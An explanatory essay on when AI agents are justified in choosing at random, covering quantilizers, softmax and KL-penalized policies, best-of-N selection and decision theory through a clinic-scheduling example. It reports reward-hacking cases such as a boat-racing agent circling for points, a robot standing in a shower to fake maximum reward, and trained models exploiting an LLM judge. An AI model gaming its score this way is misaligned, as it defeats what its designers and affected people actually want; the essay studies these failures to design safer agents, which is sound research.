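# The ethics of random choice by AI agents

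## What does it mean for an AI agent to choose at random?

An AI agent is a computer program that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions in pursuit of a goal, with little human direction. Such agents play games, steer robots, write software and manage bookings. On the usual account, an agent should rate every available action and take the one with the highest rating. Some agents instead choose by chance, either from a set of actions that are all good enough, or from all the actions with better odds for the better-rated ones. When the choice determines who gets a hospital appointment or a loan, somebody loses out by chance, and it is reasonable to ask whether that is defensible.

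The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents that learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1* defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. A deterministic policy always returns the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic policy gives each available action a probability and draws one accordingly. The difference is partly one of degree. *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a deterministic policy is a special case of a stochastic one, with all of the probability on a single action.

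The moral question here is about randomness in how an agent chooses, which is separate from randomness in the outcome of its choice. A doctor who flips a coin to decide between two drugs follows a stochastic policy, even if the effect of each drug is certain. If the doctor instead prescribes the same drug for every case of an infection, the policy is deterministic, even if the drug works for some patients and fails for others.

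### One appointment, ten schedules

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to fill its one early appointment. The agent has worked out ten possible schedules, each of which gives that appointment to a different patient. Their scores are 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. Ana gets the appointment in the schedule that scores 10, Ben in the 9 and Chen in the 8. The clinic's staff consider any schedule with a score of 8 or more good enough. The acceptable set is the set of actions that meet whatever standard the agent must meet, so here it contains the schedules that favour Ana, Ben and Chen.

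There is some reason to doubt the scores. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the real value of an action into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer cares about but left out. The agent is given only the explicit reward. This is a proxy score, a number that ranks the actions but may differ from their real value. One of Carey's examples is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and scored points by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Errors in the clinic's score could be harder to notice. If it marks patients down for missed visits, it also marks down a patient who missed two because the clinic sent the letters to an old address.

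Some methods also need a base distribution D, which is a trusted probability distribution over actions. Carey takes it from human demonstrations, so D(a) is the share of the time that the demonstrators took action a. The clinic could get its D from an experienced receptionist's booking records. For simplicity, we can assume that all ten schedules are equally common in those records, so D gives each of them 10 per cent.

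### Drawing from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2016. The announcement, MIRI's *New paper*, describes an agent based on human behaviour in this way as a compromise between a human and a machine that maximizes its score. It also presents the idea as a formal version of "satisficing", which means looking for an option that clears some threshold instead of the best one. A quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and draws from that fraction. Carey spells out the probabilities:

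- every action ranked above the boundary of the top fraction gets D(a)/q;
- the action on the boundary gets whatever probability remains, so that the total comes to 1;
- every action below the boundary gets zero.

With q = 0.3, the clinic's agent keeps the schedules of Ana, Ben and Chen and chooses each with probability 0.1/0.3, or one third. The adjustment at the boundary matters when the fraction q includes only part of an action's original probability. With q = 0.25, the agent chooses Ana's and Ben's schedules with probability 0.1/0.25, or 40 per cent, each, and Chen's with the remaining 20 per cent.

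Ties at the boundary need a convention, and the choice can matter a good deal to a patient. Carey's definition allows any order among tied actions. If a fourth patient's schedule also scored 8, level with Chen's, and q stayed at 0.3, Chen might get a one-third chance under that definition and the fourth patient none. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) instead has tied actions share the remainder in proportion to D, which would give Chen and the fourth patient a one-sixth chance each.

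Within the top fraction, a schedule's chance of being chosen comes from D, not from its score. Ana's schedule scores two points higher than Chen's but has the same chance. If the receptionist had picked Ana's schedule 2 per cent of the time, Ben's 10 per cent and Chen's 18 per cent, the same 0.3-quantilizer would pick them roughly 7, 33 and 60 per cent of the time. Ana's schedule would then be the least likely of the three to be picked, even though it scores highest.

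When q = 1, a quantilizer imitates D and ignores the score. As q approaches zero, it takes the highest-scoring action that ever occurs in D. For values in between, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D, and the safety case for quantilizers depends on this limit.

However, a top fraction is defined by rank, so it can include options that are not good enough to be acceptable. At q = 0.5, the clinic's agent would give five schedules a 20 per cent chance each, including two that the staff do not accept. In a week when no schedule scored above 4, a 0.3-quantilizer would still draw from the best 30 per cent. It draws from the acceptable set in the clinic example only because someone chose q to match that set.

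### Drawing from everything, with better odds for better scores

A softmax policy works without a base distribution and without a cut-off. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(score/T):

P(a) = exp(score(a)/T) ÷ the sum of exp(score(b)/T) over all available actions b

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. T is the temperature, a positive number that the designer sets. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the policy almost always takes the top-scoring action when T is near zero, and that the probabilities become nearly uniform when T is high. At T = 1, each extra point in an action's score multiplies its odds by about 2.7. The results for the clinic's patients would then be as follows, in per cent.

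| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chen | Other seven together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the highest score | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3-quantilizer | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Softmax, T = 0.25 | 98 | 2 | under 0.1 | under 0.001 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 63 | 23 | 9 | 5 |
| Softmax, T = 10 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 59 |
| Softmax, T = 1, acceptable set only | 67 | 24 | 9 | 0 |

Softmax takes into account how much better one action is than another. Murphy compares it with a cruder rule, epsilon-greedy, which usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random from all the actions. With two actions and a random pick one time in ten, epsilon-greedy picks the better action 95 per cent of the time, however large or small its lead. Softmax at T = 1 picks it 55 per cent of the time when the scores are 5.1 and 4.9, and 88 per cent when they are 6 and 4.

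Because of this sensitivity, the units of the score matter. If the clinic marked the same schedules out of 100 instead of 10 (100, 90, 80 and so on) and left T at 1, Ana would get the slot more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The quantilizer's probabilities would not change, because they depend only on D and the ranking. A designer who chooses a softmax policy therefore has to justify the temperature and the scale together.

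The last column of the table shows the more serious problem for a clinic. Bista (2026) notes in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that at any positive temperature, a worse action gets exponentially less probability but never none. At T = 1, the patient on the lowest schedule has about one chance in 13,000, but the seven unacceptable schedules together have one chance in twenty. An agent that filled one such slot every working day would pick an unacceptable schedule about once a month. So a softmax policy is a lottery among acceptable actions only if someone removes the unacceptable ones first, as in the bottom row.

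Softmax entered the field as a tool for learning. A 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, presents it as a way to make an agent explore. An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find out that it has underrated another one. With softmax, it tries other actions too, and tries promising ones more often than poor ones. The designer can lower the temperature over time so that the agent explores less. Exploration is a good reason for randomness during training, but it gives little reason for randomness in an agent that has stopped learning and is handing out appointments.

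### Words and actions

Many current agents run on language models, which ordinarily make softmax draws themselves. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the softmax rule turns those scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, a guide for developers, describes two controls on the draw, temperature and top-P. Top-P removes the less probable tokens before the draw. If tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and top-P is 0.5, only A or B can come next. This resembles the filter the clinic needs, but top-P removes tokens because they are improbable, and an unacceptable schedule can be quite probable.

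Drawing tokens differs from drawing among actions that the agent has considered. Suppose the clinic asks a language model which patient should have the slot. The probabilities of "Ana" and "Ben" as the next word depend on the prompt and the model's training, and the model can answer without anyone having scored the possible schedules. Often the model writes out some reasoning first, and one patient may be almost certain by the time it reaches the name. A word drawn by chance early in that reasoning can then change which patient the model names. The outcome varies from run to run, with odds that the clinic did not set.

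A clinic that wants a lottery with known odds is better off running it outside the model. Its software can list the schedules, remove the unacceptable ones and use a random number generator to pick from the rest. Some models don't let users change sampling settings such as temperature. According to LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any request with a non-default temperature. According to the documentation for Kimi, a family of Chinese models, the temperature of one model cannot be changed. Where users can set the temperature to zero, doing so does not completely remove chance. Google Cloud describes responses at that setting as "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible.

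### Seeds

The random numbers usually come from arithmetic. A typical generator starts from a number called the seed and computes a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always yields the same sequence, which is why computer scientists call such numbers pseudorandom. To carry out the 0.3-quantilizer's draw, the clinic's software could take the next number in the sequence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and give the slot to Ana if the number is below one third, to Ben if between one third and two thirds, and to Chen otherwise.

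Anyone who knows the program, the seed and the position in the sequence can predict the winner. The draw is random in the sense that the patients and staff, who lack that knowledge, cannot predict it. This is enough for most practical purposes, provided that nobody with an interest in the result picks the seed.

Seeds also make it possible to repeat a draw. In an example for developers from Cohere, a company that sells language models, two requests for a random word with the seed set to 45 both return "onomatopoeia". Cohere warns that updates to the model may invalidate a seed. Google Cloud promises only a best effort to return the same response, and notes that changing the model or settings such as temperature can alter the result. Draws from a separate generator are easier to repeat. If the clinic keeps the list of schedules, their probabilities, the seed and the version of the program,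 it can rerun the draw months later and get the same patient.

### What the draw is for

In the clinic example, each schedule favours a different patient, so a random choice between schedules is also a random choice between patients. Real cases are often less simple. Suppose two of the three acceptable schedules give the slot to Ana and differ only in which room she uses, while the third gives it to Ben. If the agent gives each schedule an equal chance, Ana has two chances in three and Ben has one. Her chance is twice his because of how the software happened to list the options, not because anyone judged that it should be. If all the acceptable schedules gave the slot to Ana, the agent would still be choosing at random, but only between rooms.

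A designer might defend a random choice on grounds of safety, fairness or tie-breaking, which are easy to confuse. The safety argument is that the top-rated action may rank first because of a flaw in the proxy score, and drawing from a trusted range of actions keeps the agent from relying entirely on that one. The fairness argument is that Ana, Ben and Chen each have some claim to the slot, meaning a reason to give it to them that is owed to them personally, and perhaps each is owed a chance when only one can have it. Tie-breaking requires only that the options are equally good and the agent has to take one of them.

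OpenAI explains that when several actions tie for the highest value, an optimal policy may choose among them at random, but there is always an optimal policy that chooses deterministically. Turner and Tadepalli include in their analysis an agent that maximizes reward and breaks ties with equal odds. Such an agent chooses at random only when its highest scores are equal. The clinic's scores of 10, 9 and 8 are not tied, so anyone who defends its draw as a tie-break must also claim that gaps of one or two points are meaningless.

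One way to tell the justifications apart is to ask what could replace the draw. If alphabetical order would work just as well, the draw was breaking a tie. If a score the clinic had good reason to trust would make the draw unnecessary, the draw was there for safety. But Ben might object to both replacements because he had a claim to the slot and never had a chance of getting it. In that case the draw was there for fairness. Fairness also affects what the odds should be. A softmax policy at T = 1 makes Ana about seven times as likely as Chen to get the slot because she scored two points higher. If the draw is for the patients' sake, someone should be able to explain to Chen why two points make that much difference.

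## Why might a random choice be safer than the best-looking one?

Searching for a high score also tends to turn up errors in the score. Suppose an agent rates thousands of actions with a proxy score that is about right for most of them and far too high for a few. Those few move up the ranking, so the top action is more likely than an ordinary one to be overrated. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item, and so pays too much. Rating more actions makes the problem worse, because there are more chances of a large error.

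Taylor's argument for quantilizers concerns cases where such an error could be dangerous. MIRI's announcement gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and causes a crash, because its score doesn't penalize crashes. An agent meant to reduce cancer might do so by increasing the rate of another fatal illness. People who work on these tasks hardly ever do such things, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour should rarely do them either.

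### A limit on hidden costs

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the proxy score leaves out. Nobody needs to know which actions carry this cost or how large it is. The only assumption is that it is never negative. Taylor proved that the expected hidden cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected hidden cost of drawing straight from the base distribution D. The proof uses the cap from the previous section: the quantilizer's probability Q(a) of taking any action is at most D(a)/q. Therefore

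expected cost under Q = sum of Q(a) × c(a)

≤ sum of (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under D.

To apply this to disasters, let c(a) be 1 for a disastrous action and 0 for any other. The expected cost is then the probability of disaster. If the base distribution causes a disaster once in a million choices, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000 and a 0.01-quantilizer at most once in 10,000. The true figure may be much lower. The 0.01-quantilizer reaches its limit only if all the disastrous actions are in the top 1 per cent of the ranking. If they are spread evenly through the ranking, it causes disasters no more often than the base distribution does.

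Suppose one of the clinic's ten schedules omits a blood test that a patient needs before an operation, and the score ignores blood tests. The receptionist picks that schedule 10 per cent of the time. If it has the top score, an agent that maximizes the score always picks it, while a 0.3-quantilizer picks it one time in three. But if the flaw is in Ben's schedule, which comes second, the maximizer avoids it and the quantilizer still picks it one time in three. Quantilizing therefore limits how bad things get when the flaw is in the worst possible place, but it can be riskier than maximizing when the flaw is elsewhere.

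A quantilizer also has the highest expected score of any policy with the same guarantee on expected cost. A policy that took an action a with probability above D(a)/q would exceed the cost limit if all the hidden cost lay in that action. Any policy with the guarantee must therefore keep the probability of each action at or below D(a)/q, and the quantilizer gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as this cap allows.

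### What the randomness contributes

A deterministic policy gives one action a probability of 1. If people take that action once in a million choices, the policy takes it a million times as often as they do, and its hidden harm could be a million times theirs. Many agents have so many options, such as every possible movement of a robot arm, that people would almost never choose any particular one. Carey shows that when the options form a continuum, always taking one fixed action has no limit on its worst-case loss. This is true even of an agent that picks the action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behaviour, because it still gives all the probability to one action.

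An agent doesn't need to choose at random if people take some action at least a fraction q of the time, because it can always take that action and stay within the cap. For example, if the receptionist gave the early slot to the longest-waiting patient on most days, the agent could safely do so every day. The clinic doesn't have this option when q = 0.3, because each of its ten equally common schedules is used only a tenth of the time.

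Random choice can protect an agent against errors in its score because those errors often coincide with what the agent prefers. If the errors fell at random, randomizing the choice would achieve nothing, as *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) points out. One of the paper's examples is a household robot that stands in the shower because water short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper compares the situation to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on average but slow on certain inputs. Programmers often shuffle the input first so that no particular input is reliably slow. A designer who knew how likely each error was would not need to randomize, since randomizing cannot raise expected utility. Randomizing helps a designer who doesn't know these probabilities and wants protection against the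 worst case.

Everitt and colleagues quantify this protection. Their agent first visits every possible situation, then picks one at random from those with a reward reading above a threshold and stays in it. If many situations are truly rewarding and at most 0.1 per cent give false readings, the agent gets at most about 0.06 less reward per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, than an agent that knows the true rewards. Under similar conditions, agents that look for the highest reward can lose nearly all the reward they could have had.

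It also matters what the agent draws from. In another of their examples, one action leads to a good situation with an accurate reading just below 1, and every other action leads to a worthless situation with a false reading of 1. A softmax policy over actions nearly always ends up in the worthless situation, because most actions lead there. An agent that draws between the two situations gets the good one half the time. Taylor's quantilizer would also fail if D gave every action the same probability, because its top fraction would consist entirely of bad actions. Just as Ana's chance doubled when the clinic's software listed her schedule twice, a flaw that appears in a hundred options has a hundred chances of being drawn.

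### Can the base distribution be trusted?

The guarantee compares the agent with people, so it offers little protection if people often cause the harm themselves. If D leads to disaster once in a hundred choices, a 0.01-quantilizer could cause disaster with every choice and still be within its limit. This would happen if the harmful actions were the best-scoring 1 per cent, which is quite possible when causing the harm is the easiest way to get a high score.

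A designer therefore needs to estimate how often the harm occurs under D, which is difficult when the harm is rare. Suppose the clinic has records of 3,000 bookings without a disaster. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this only rules out a disaster rate above about one in a thousand. The guarantee for a 0.01-quantilizer would then be a disaster rate of no more than one in ten. The clinic could choose a larger q, but the agent would then act more like the receptionist, and its bookings would score lower on average.

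According to MIRI, quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. A receptionist who sometimes bends the rules might do a few patients great harm and others just as much good, so the hidden effects cancel out on average. But the top fraction of actions could include the harmful exceptions and leave out the helpful ones, in which case the quantilizer would do the harm without the good that offset it.

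Often the designer has only a model trained to imitate the people who produced D, not D itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a good imitator should be unsure what a person would do in a new situation, so it must give some probability to actions the person would never take. An agent can then amplify that probability. Their argument is about a penalty, described below, but a similar problem can arise with a quantilizer. If the receptionist would never cancel a whole day's appointments, but the model gives this a probability of one in 10,000, a 0.01-quantilizer based on the model could do it one day in a hundred. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This avoids the problem in theory, but the exact method is too demanding to compute.

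### Many small choices

Taylor's limit applies to a single choice. Suppose an agent makes n choices in a row and quantilizes each one separately. Each step can make an action up to 1/q times as likely as it was under D. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a whole sequence can become up to (1/q)^n times as likely. With q = 0.1, this factor reaches a million after six steps, so a disaster that would follow from one human sequence in a million could become certain.

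Even a mild quantilizer can act like a maximizer if it makes each small choice separately. Suppose a trading agent decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and people do each half the time. With q = 0.5, the top half of the base distribution contains exactly one of the two options, so the agent always takes the one with the higher score. After 20 minutes it has picked one sequence out of about a million, the same one a maximizer would have picked.

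The problem is less serious if the hidden harm from each booking depends only on that booking. The total expected harm is then at most 1/q times the human total, however many bookings there are. This limit doesn't cover harm that comes from a combination of bookings. For example, each day's schedule might be reasonable while the same patient misses out every day for a month, and nobody looking at a single day would notice.

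The agent could instead quantilize once, over complete plans, which keeps the original limit of 1/q but gives up some of the score. Suppose an agent chooses two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum, with every pair equally likely under D. If it picks each number separately from the top eighth, the sum averages about 1.88 and the hidden harm can be up to 64 times that of D. If it picks from the top eighth of all pairs, the sum averages about 1.67 and the hidden harm can be up to 8 times that of D.

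For longer tasks, ranking complete plans may be impractical, and there may be few human examples of any complete plan. Everitt and colleagues also point out that many different plans can depend on the same false reward reading. If a thousand plans all lead to the shower that causes the false reading, choosing one at random is no safer than choosing one deliberately. They define an agent whose plans must get their reward from different places, but describe it as a theoretical construction unsuitable for practical use.

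### When copying or maximizing is better

Carey asks when quantilizing has a better guarantee than two simpler policies, imitating people and maximizing the score. He assumes that people may leave things that matter out of the written score but mostly handle them well in practice. In their demonstrations, the implicit reward, which covers what the score omits, averages at least −k. In the clinic, k would be the average hidden harm from the receptionist's choices, in points.

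If hidden losses can be large and there are no hidden benefits, quantilizing with a suitable q has the best guarantee. The guaranteed performance is the quantilizer's expected score minus k/q. The table applies this formula to the clinic, where the receptionist picks all ten schedules equally often. Imitation means q = 1, and always choosing Ana's schedule means q = 0.1.

| Average hidden cost of the receptionist's choices (k) | Imitate | 0.3-quantilizer | Maximize |
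|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.45 | 8.83 | 9.50 |
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 7.33 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −7.67 | −40.00 |

In the middle row, 0.3 is the best possible value of q. The clinic might as well take the top score when the hidden costs are very small, and it should copy the receptionist when they are large. The case for drawing from a top fraction is strongest between these extremes, where the score leaves out something that matters but people rarely get that part badly wrong.

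The other assumptions Carey considers are less favourable to quantilizers. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, then either imitating or maximizing has a better guarantee than any quantilizer in between. A maximizer can lose no more than the limit, so it may as well aim for the top score. If both losses and benefits are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. Huge hidden benefits may balance huge hidden losses in what people do, and any change to the odds of each action could upset that balance.

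In experiments from 2019, Carey also trained agents on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. A car had to reach a finish line but was scored for moving right, a hopping robot had to travel forward but was scored for leaning, and a pinball player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball. In all three, the maximizer got a high score but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. The experiments suggest that much of the safety came from staying close to human behaviour, and that using the score as well helped only occasionally.

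### Penalties for straying from a reference model

Developers of language models use a related method. They start from a reference model, for example one trained to imitate human writing, and train it to earn a high score while subtracting a penalty for straying from the reference. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy P and the reference D:

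KL(P, D) = sum of P(a) × log(P(a)/D(a))

This is zero when the two are identical, and it is large when P often does things that D rarely does. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

expected score under P − T × KL(P, D),

where T is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty. The solution is a softmax reweighting of the reference:

P*(a) = D(a) × exp(score(a)/T) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of D(b) × exp(score(b)/T) over all actions b, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the solution by taking the logarithm of the formula for P* and using it to replace the score in the quantity above, which gives T × log Z − T × KL(P, P*). The first term does not depend on P, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when P equals P*.

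The reweighted policy is the same as the previous section's softmax policy when D gives every action the same probability, and T is the temperature in both. Suppose the receptionist who picked Ana's schedule 2 per cent of the time, Ben's 10 and Chen's 18 picked each of the other seven 10 per cent of the time. At T = 1, the reweighted policy picks Ana's about 22 per cent of the time, Ben's 41 and Chen's 27, compared with 7, 33 and 60 for the 0.3-quantilizer.

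*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) describes this reweighting as updating beliefs. The reference is the starting belief about what to write, and the score acts as evidence. The paper also shows that training for the score alone makes the model's distribution collapse, so it loses its original variety. The penalty keeps the trained policy random.

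A KL penalty doesn't limit hidden costs the way a quantilizer does. Suppose people take a disastrous action once in a million choices, every ordinary action scores 10, and an error gives the disastrous action a score of 30. With a penalty weight of T = 1, the error multiplies the action's odds by e^20, or about 485 million, and the agent takes it 99.8 per cent of the time. A 0.01-quantilizer would take it once in 10,000 choices, even if the false score were a thousand times higher. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training with automatic answer-checkers, notes that the penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. Exploiting the checker stays rare only if it was rare in the reference policy and the permitted change is small.

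Cohen and colleagues prove a more worrying result for penalties based on a learned imitator. Once something unprecedented happens, there is a policy that gets nearly the maximum score while straying only a little from the imitator. How far it must stray depends mainly on how simple the goal and the event are to describe, and a safer human demonstrator makes no difference. This is because the imitator still gives some probability to simple hypotheses that no past behaviour contradicts, such as "the person behaves normally until this event and then pursues the score at all costs". More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. In an experiment with the Mixtral-8x7B language model as the reference, a trained agent exploited the probability that the model still gave to simple behaviour, with results that were bad but not catastrophic.

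### Does softer optimization work in practice?

Much of the recent evidence comes from best-of-N sampling. A reference language model writes N responses, a second model scores them, and the software returns the one with the highest score. The selection is deterministic, but the candidates are drawn at random. A response is at most N times as likely to appear among N draws as in a single draw. So by the same proof as before, the expected hidden harm is at most N times that of the reference model, which is also the limit for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. As N grows, this limit becomes weaker and errors in the score can do more harm.

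Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that with an imperfect score, performance can get worse once N passes a certain point. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the scores of the chosen answers kept rising. Their alternative accepts or rejects candidates at random, with a penalty that grows faster than the KL penalty when a response becomes much more likely than it was under the reference model. In theory and in their experiments, its accuracy did not fall as N grew.

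They also show that no selection method can fully make up for a poor reference model. For any method, there are cases where the loss compared with a good policy is at least √C × ε / 4. ε is the typical error of the score on the reference model's own responses, and C measures how much more often the good policy gives its answers than the reference does. With an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and C = 100, the loss in these cases is at least 0.25. A trusted distribution that rarely includes good actions can therefore lead to much worse results than a good policy, even if it is safe.

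Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n, which chooses among the n candidates by a softmax draw instead of taking the top score. In one experiment, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt with a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, and made the proxy score correct except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a worse response. When this reversal affected the top 5 per cent, soft selection with the best temperature achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than taking the top score, starting from around 50 candidates. In a more realistic experiment, they trained small scoring models on preference data, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. With a suitable temperature, soft selection reached the peak of true performance and avoided the later decline. When the proxy always conflicted with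 the true reward, the best policy was the reference model.

These gains depend on finding the right temperature, and the paper's main method needs a sample of true rewards to find it. A clinic could get that sample by having doctors review a few hundred schedules. It would be harder to get a sample that accounts for a harm that appears only years later, or one that nobody has thought of.

Results from training are less encouraging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B to score well with a judge built from another language model, Qwen3-14B. The researchers tried KL penalties with weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty, and then had a stronger model evaluate the results. The trained models exploited the first judge in much the same way at every weight. A stronger penalty might have prevented this,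 but it would also have left less room for improvement. Perhaps the tricks that earned undeserved scores were already fairly common in the original model's writing, so staying close to that model would give little protection.

The most direct evidence about agents that act in the physical world comes from simulated robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision the model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers then added errors to the simulator's predictions and ran each of 60 tasks ten times. When the robot carried out the first movement the model proposed, it finished the task without breaking a safety rule 43.8 per cent of the time and broke a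 rule 10.3 per cent of the time.

| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, top score of 75 | Safe completion, softmax | Rule broken, top score of 75 | Rule broken, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Object positions are noisy | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Softmax selection did better in every row, but the differences are small. Each completion rate has a margin of error of about three points, and the softmax figures come from the most successful of several temperatures. The best temperature also varied a lot. Relative to the spread of the scores, it was eight times as high for noisy positions as for the weak arm. Khattar and colleagues call the method a modest mitigation and found no single temperature that was best throughout. Errors in the simulator can't fully explain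 softmax's advantage. Taking the top score with an accurate simulator gave 49.8 per cent safe completion, which is less than softmax achieved with two of the faulty ones. The score covered only the next five steps, so it was imperfect even when the simulator was accurate.

In the same study, the researchers also tried removing every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe and then taking the best of the rest. On the same set of saved decisions with noisy positions, this method picked a movement that was actually unsafe 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75 candidates. A filter cannot remove a dangerous action if it relies on the same mistaken prediction that made the action look good. The clinic's staff would have this problem if they used only the agent's scores to decide which schedules were acceptable.

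Some researchers try to correct the score instead of relying on it less. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that scoring models are often accurate only on typical responses. It subtracts a penalty that is larger for more unusual responses, then picks the response with the highest adjusted score. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies a similar idea to training, using a scoring model designed not to overestimate. It reports that a KL penalty can rule out good policies just because they differ from the reference, and that the cautious scoring model makes this penalty unnecessary.

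If such corrections were reliable, an agent could go back to taking the top-rated action, and the safety case for a random choice would be much weaker. With best-of-N, the hidden cost would still be at most N times the reference model's. An agent that searched all possible actions for the highest corrected score would have no such limit, and its safety would depend on the correction catching every serious error.

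## Can an agent that ranks its options have reason to choose at random?

Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, contains a short argument that randomizing never helps. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If an agent takes each action a with probability P(a), then

expected utility of the draw = sum of P(a) × expected utility of a.

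The right-hand side is an average, so it cannot exceed the largest number being averaged. If we take the clinic's scores at face value, an equal draw between Ana, Ben and Chen is worth (10 + 9 + 8)/3 = 9 points, while choosing Ana's schedule is worth 10. Giving Ana better odds raises the average, but the average reaches 10 only when she is certain to get the slot.

*Why Be Random?* (Icard 2019) calls this the Bayesian argument against randomization. It applies to any agent that can assign a probability to every way the world might be, including the ways its scores might be wrong. Suppose the staff know that exactly one of the three schedules omits a blood test, that the omission lowers a schedule's score by 6 points, and that each schedule is equally likely to be the faulty one. Each schedule's expected score then falls by 2 points, to 8 for Ana's, 7 for Ben's and 6 for Chen's. Ana's still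 comes first, and the draw has an expected score of only 7.

An agent that maximizes expected utility may therefore randomize only among options that tie for the top, and even then it has no need to. Zollman (2020) points out in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that if two options tie, every coin flip between them, fair or biased, is as good as either one. The standard theory doesn't explain why people sometimes go out of their way to flip a coin, or why they usually want it to be fair.

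Anyone who thinks a draw can be strictly better than all of its possible results must deny that the draw's value is the average of theirs. One way to do this, used in the safety case for quantilizers, is to judge a policy by its worst case. Suppose the staff have no idea how likely each schedule is to be the faulty one. In the worst case, Ana's schedule is worth 4, Ben's 3 and Chen's 2. The equal draw is worth 7 whichever schedule is faulty, because it has a one-third chance of losing 6 points. The draw therefore beats the best single schedule by 3 points. Zollman discusses a more general rule, Γ-maximin, for agents who cannot settle on a single set of probabilities. Such an agent works out each option's lowest expected utility under any of the probabilities it considers possible, then chooses the option for which this is highest.

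### When time or memory runs out

Icard accepts the Bayesian argument for an agent with unlimited resources, but defends two reasons for real agents to randomize. One is that an agent may have to act before it has finished thinking, and the best option it knows of may be a random one. A footballer taking a penalty might do better by working out which way the goalkeeper will dive, but has only a fraction of a second to decide. Picking a side at random at least guarantees an even chance that the goalkeeper dives the other way. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Icard quotes, held that every randomized method has a better non-randomized alternative that takes more thinking. Even if he is right, an agent may not have time to find that alternative.

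The clinic's designer is in a similar position. Until the designer knows how often each kind of error occurs, a draw that limits hidden harms may be the best method available. This defence gets weaker as the designer learns more. It also applies only to the designer, since the agent has plenty of time to compare ten numbers.

Icard's other reason for choosing at random is limited memory. A driver, for example, will pass 35 stop signs at empty junctions. At each one there is a one-in-ten chance that a police officer is watching, and a driver who is caught not stopping loses 20 points. Stopping causes wear that builds up, so stopping K times loses 1.1^K points in total. The best plan is to stop at 32 of the signs and drive through any three, for an expected loss of about 27.1 points. A driver who cannot remember the earlier signs cannot follow this plan. Always stopping loses 28.1 points, and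 never stopping loses about 70 on average. But if the driver has a one-in-ten chance of driving through each sign without stopping, the expected loss is about 27.4, which is lower than for either fixed habit.

The advantage is larger in another of Icard's examples, where an agent watches repeated flips of a coin and has to say whether it lands heads 99 per cent of the time or 90 per cent. Both are equally likely at the start, and the agent's memory can hold only its current guess. The best fixed rule is to guess 99 until the first tails and 90 from then on. Tails eventually comes up with either coin, so this rule is right 68 per cent of the time after 100 flips but hardly better than chance after 500. If the agent instead has a 3 per cent chance of switching back to 99 each time it sees heads, it stays right about 77 per cent of the time.

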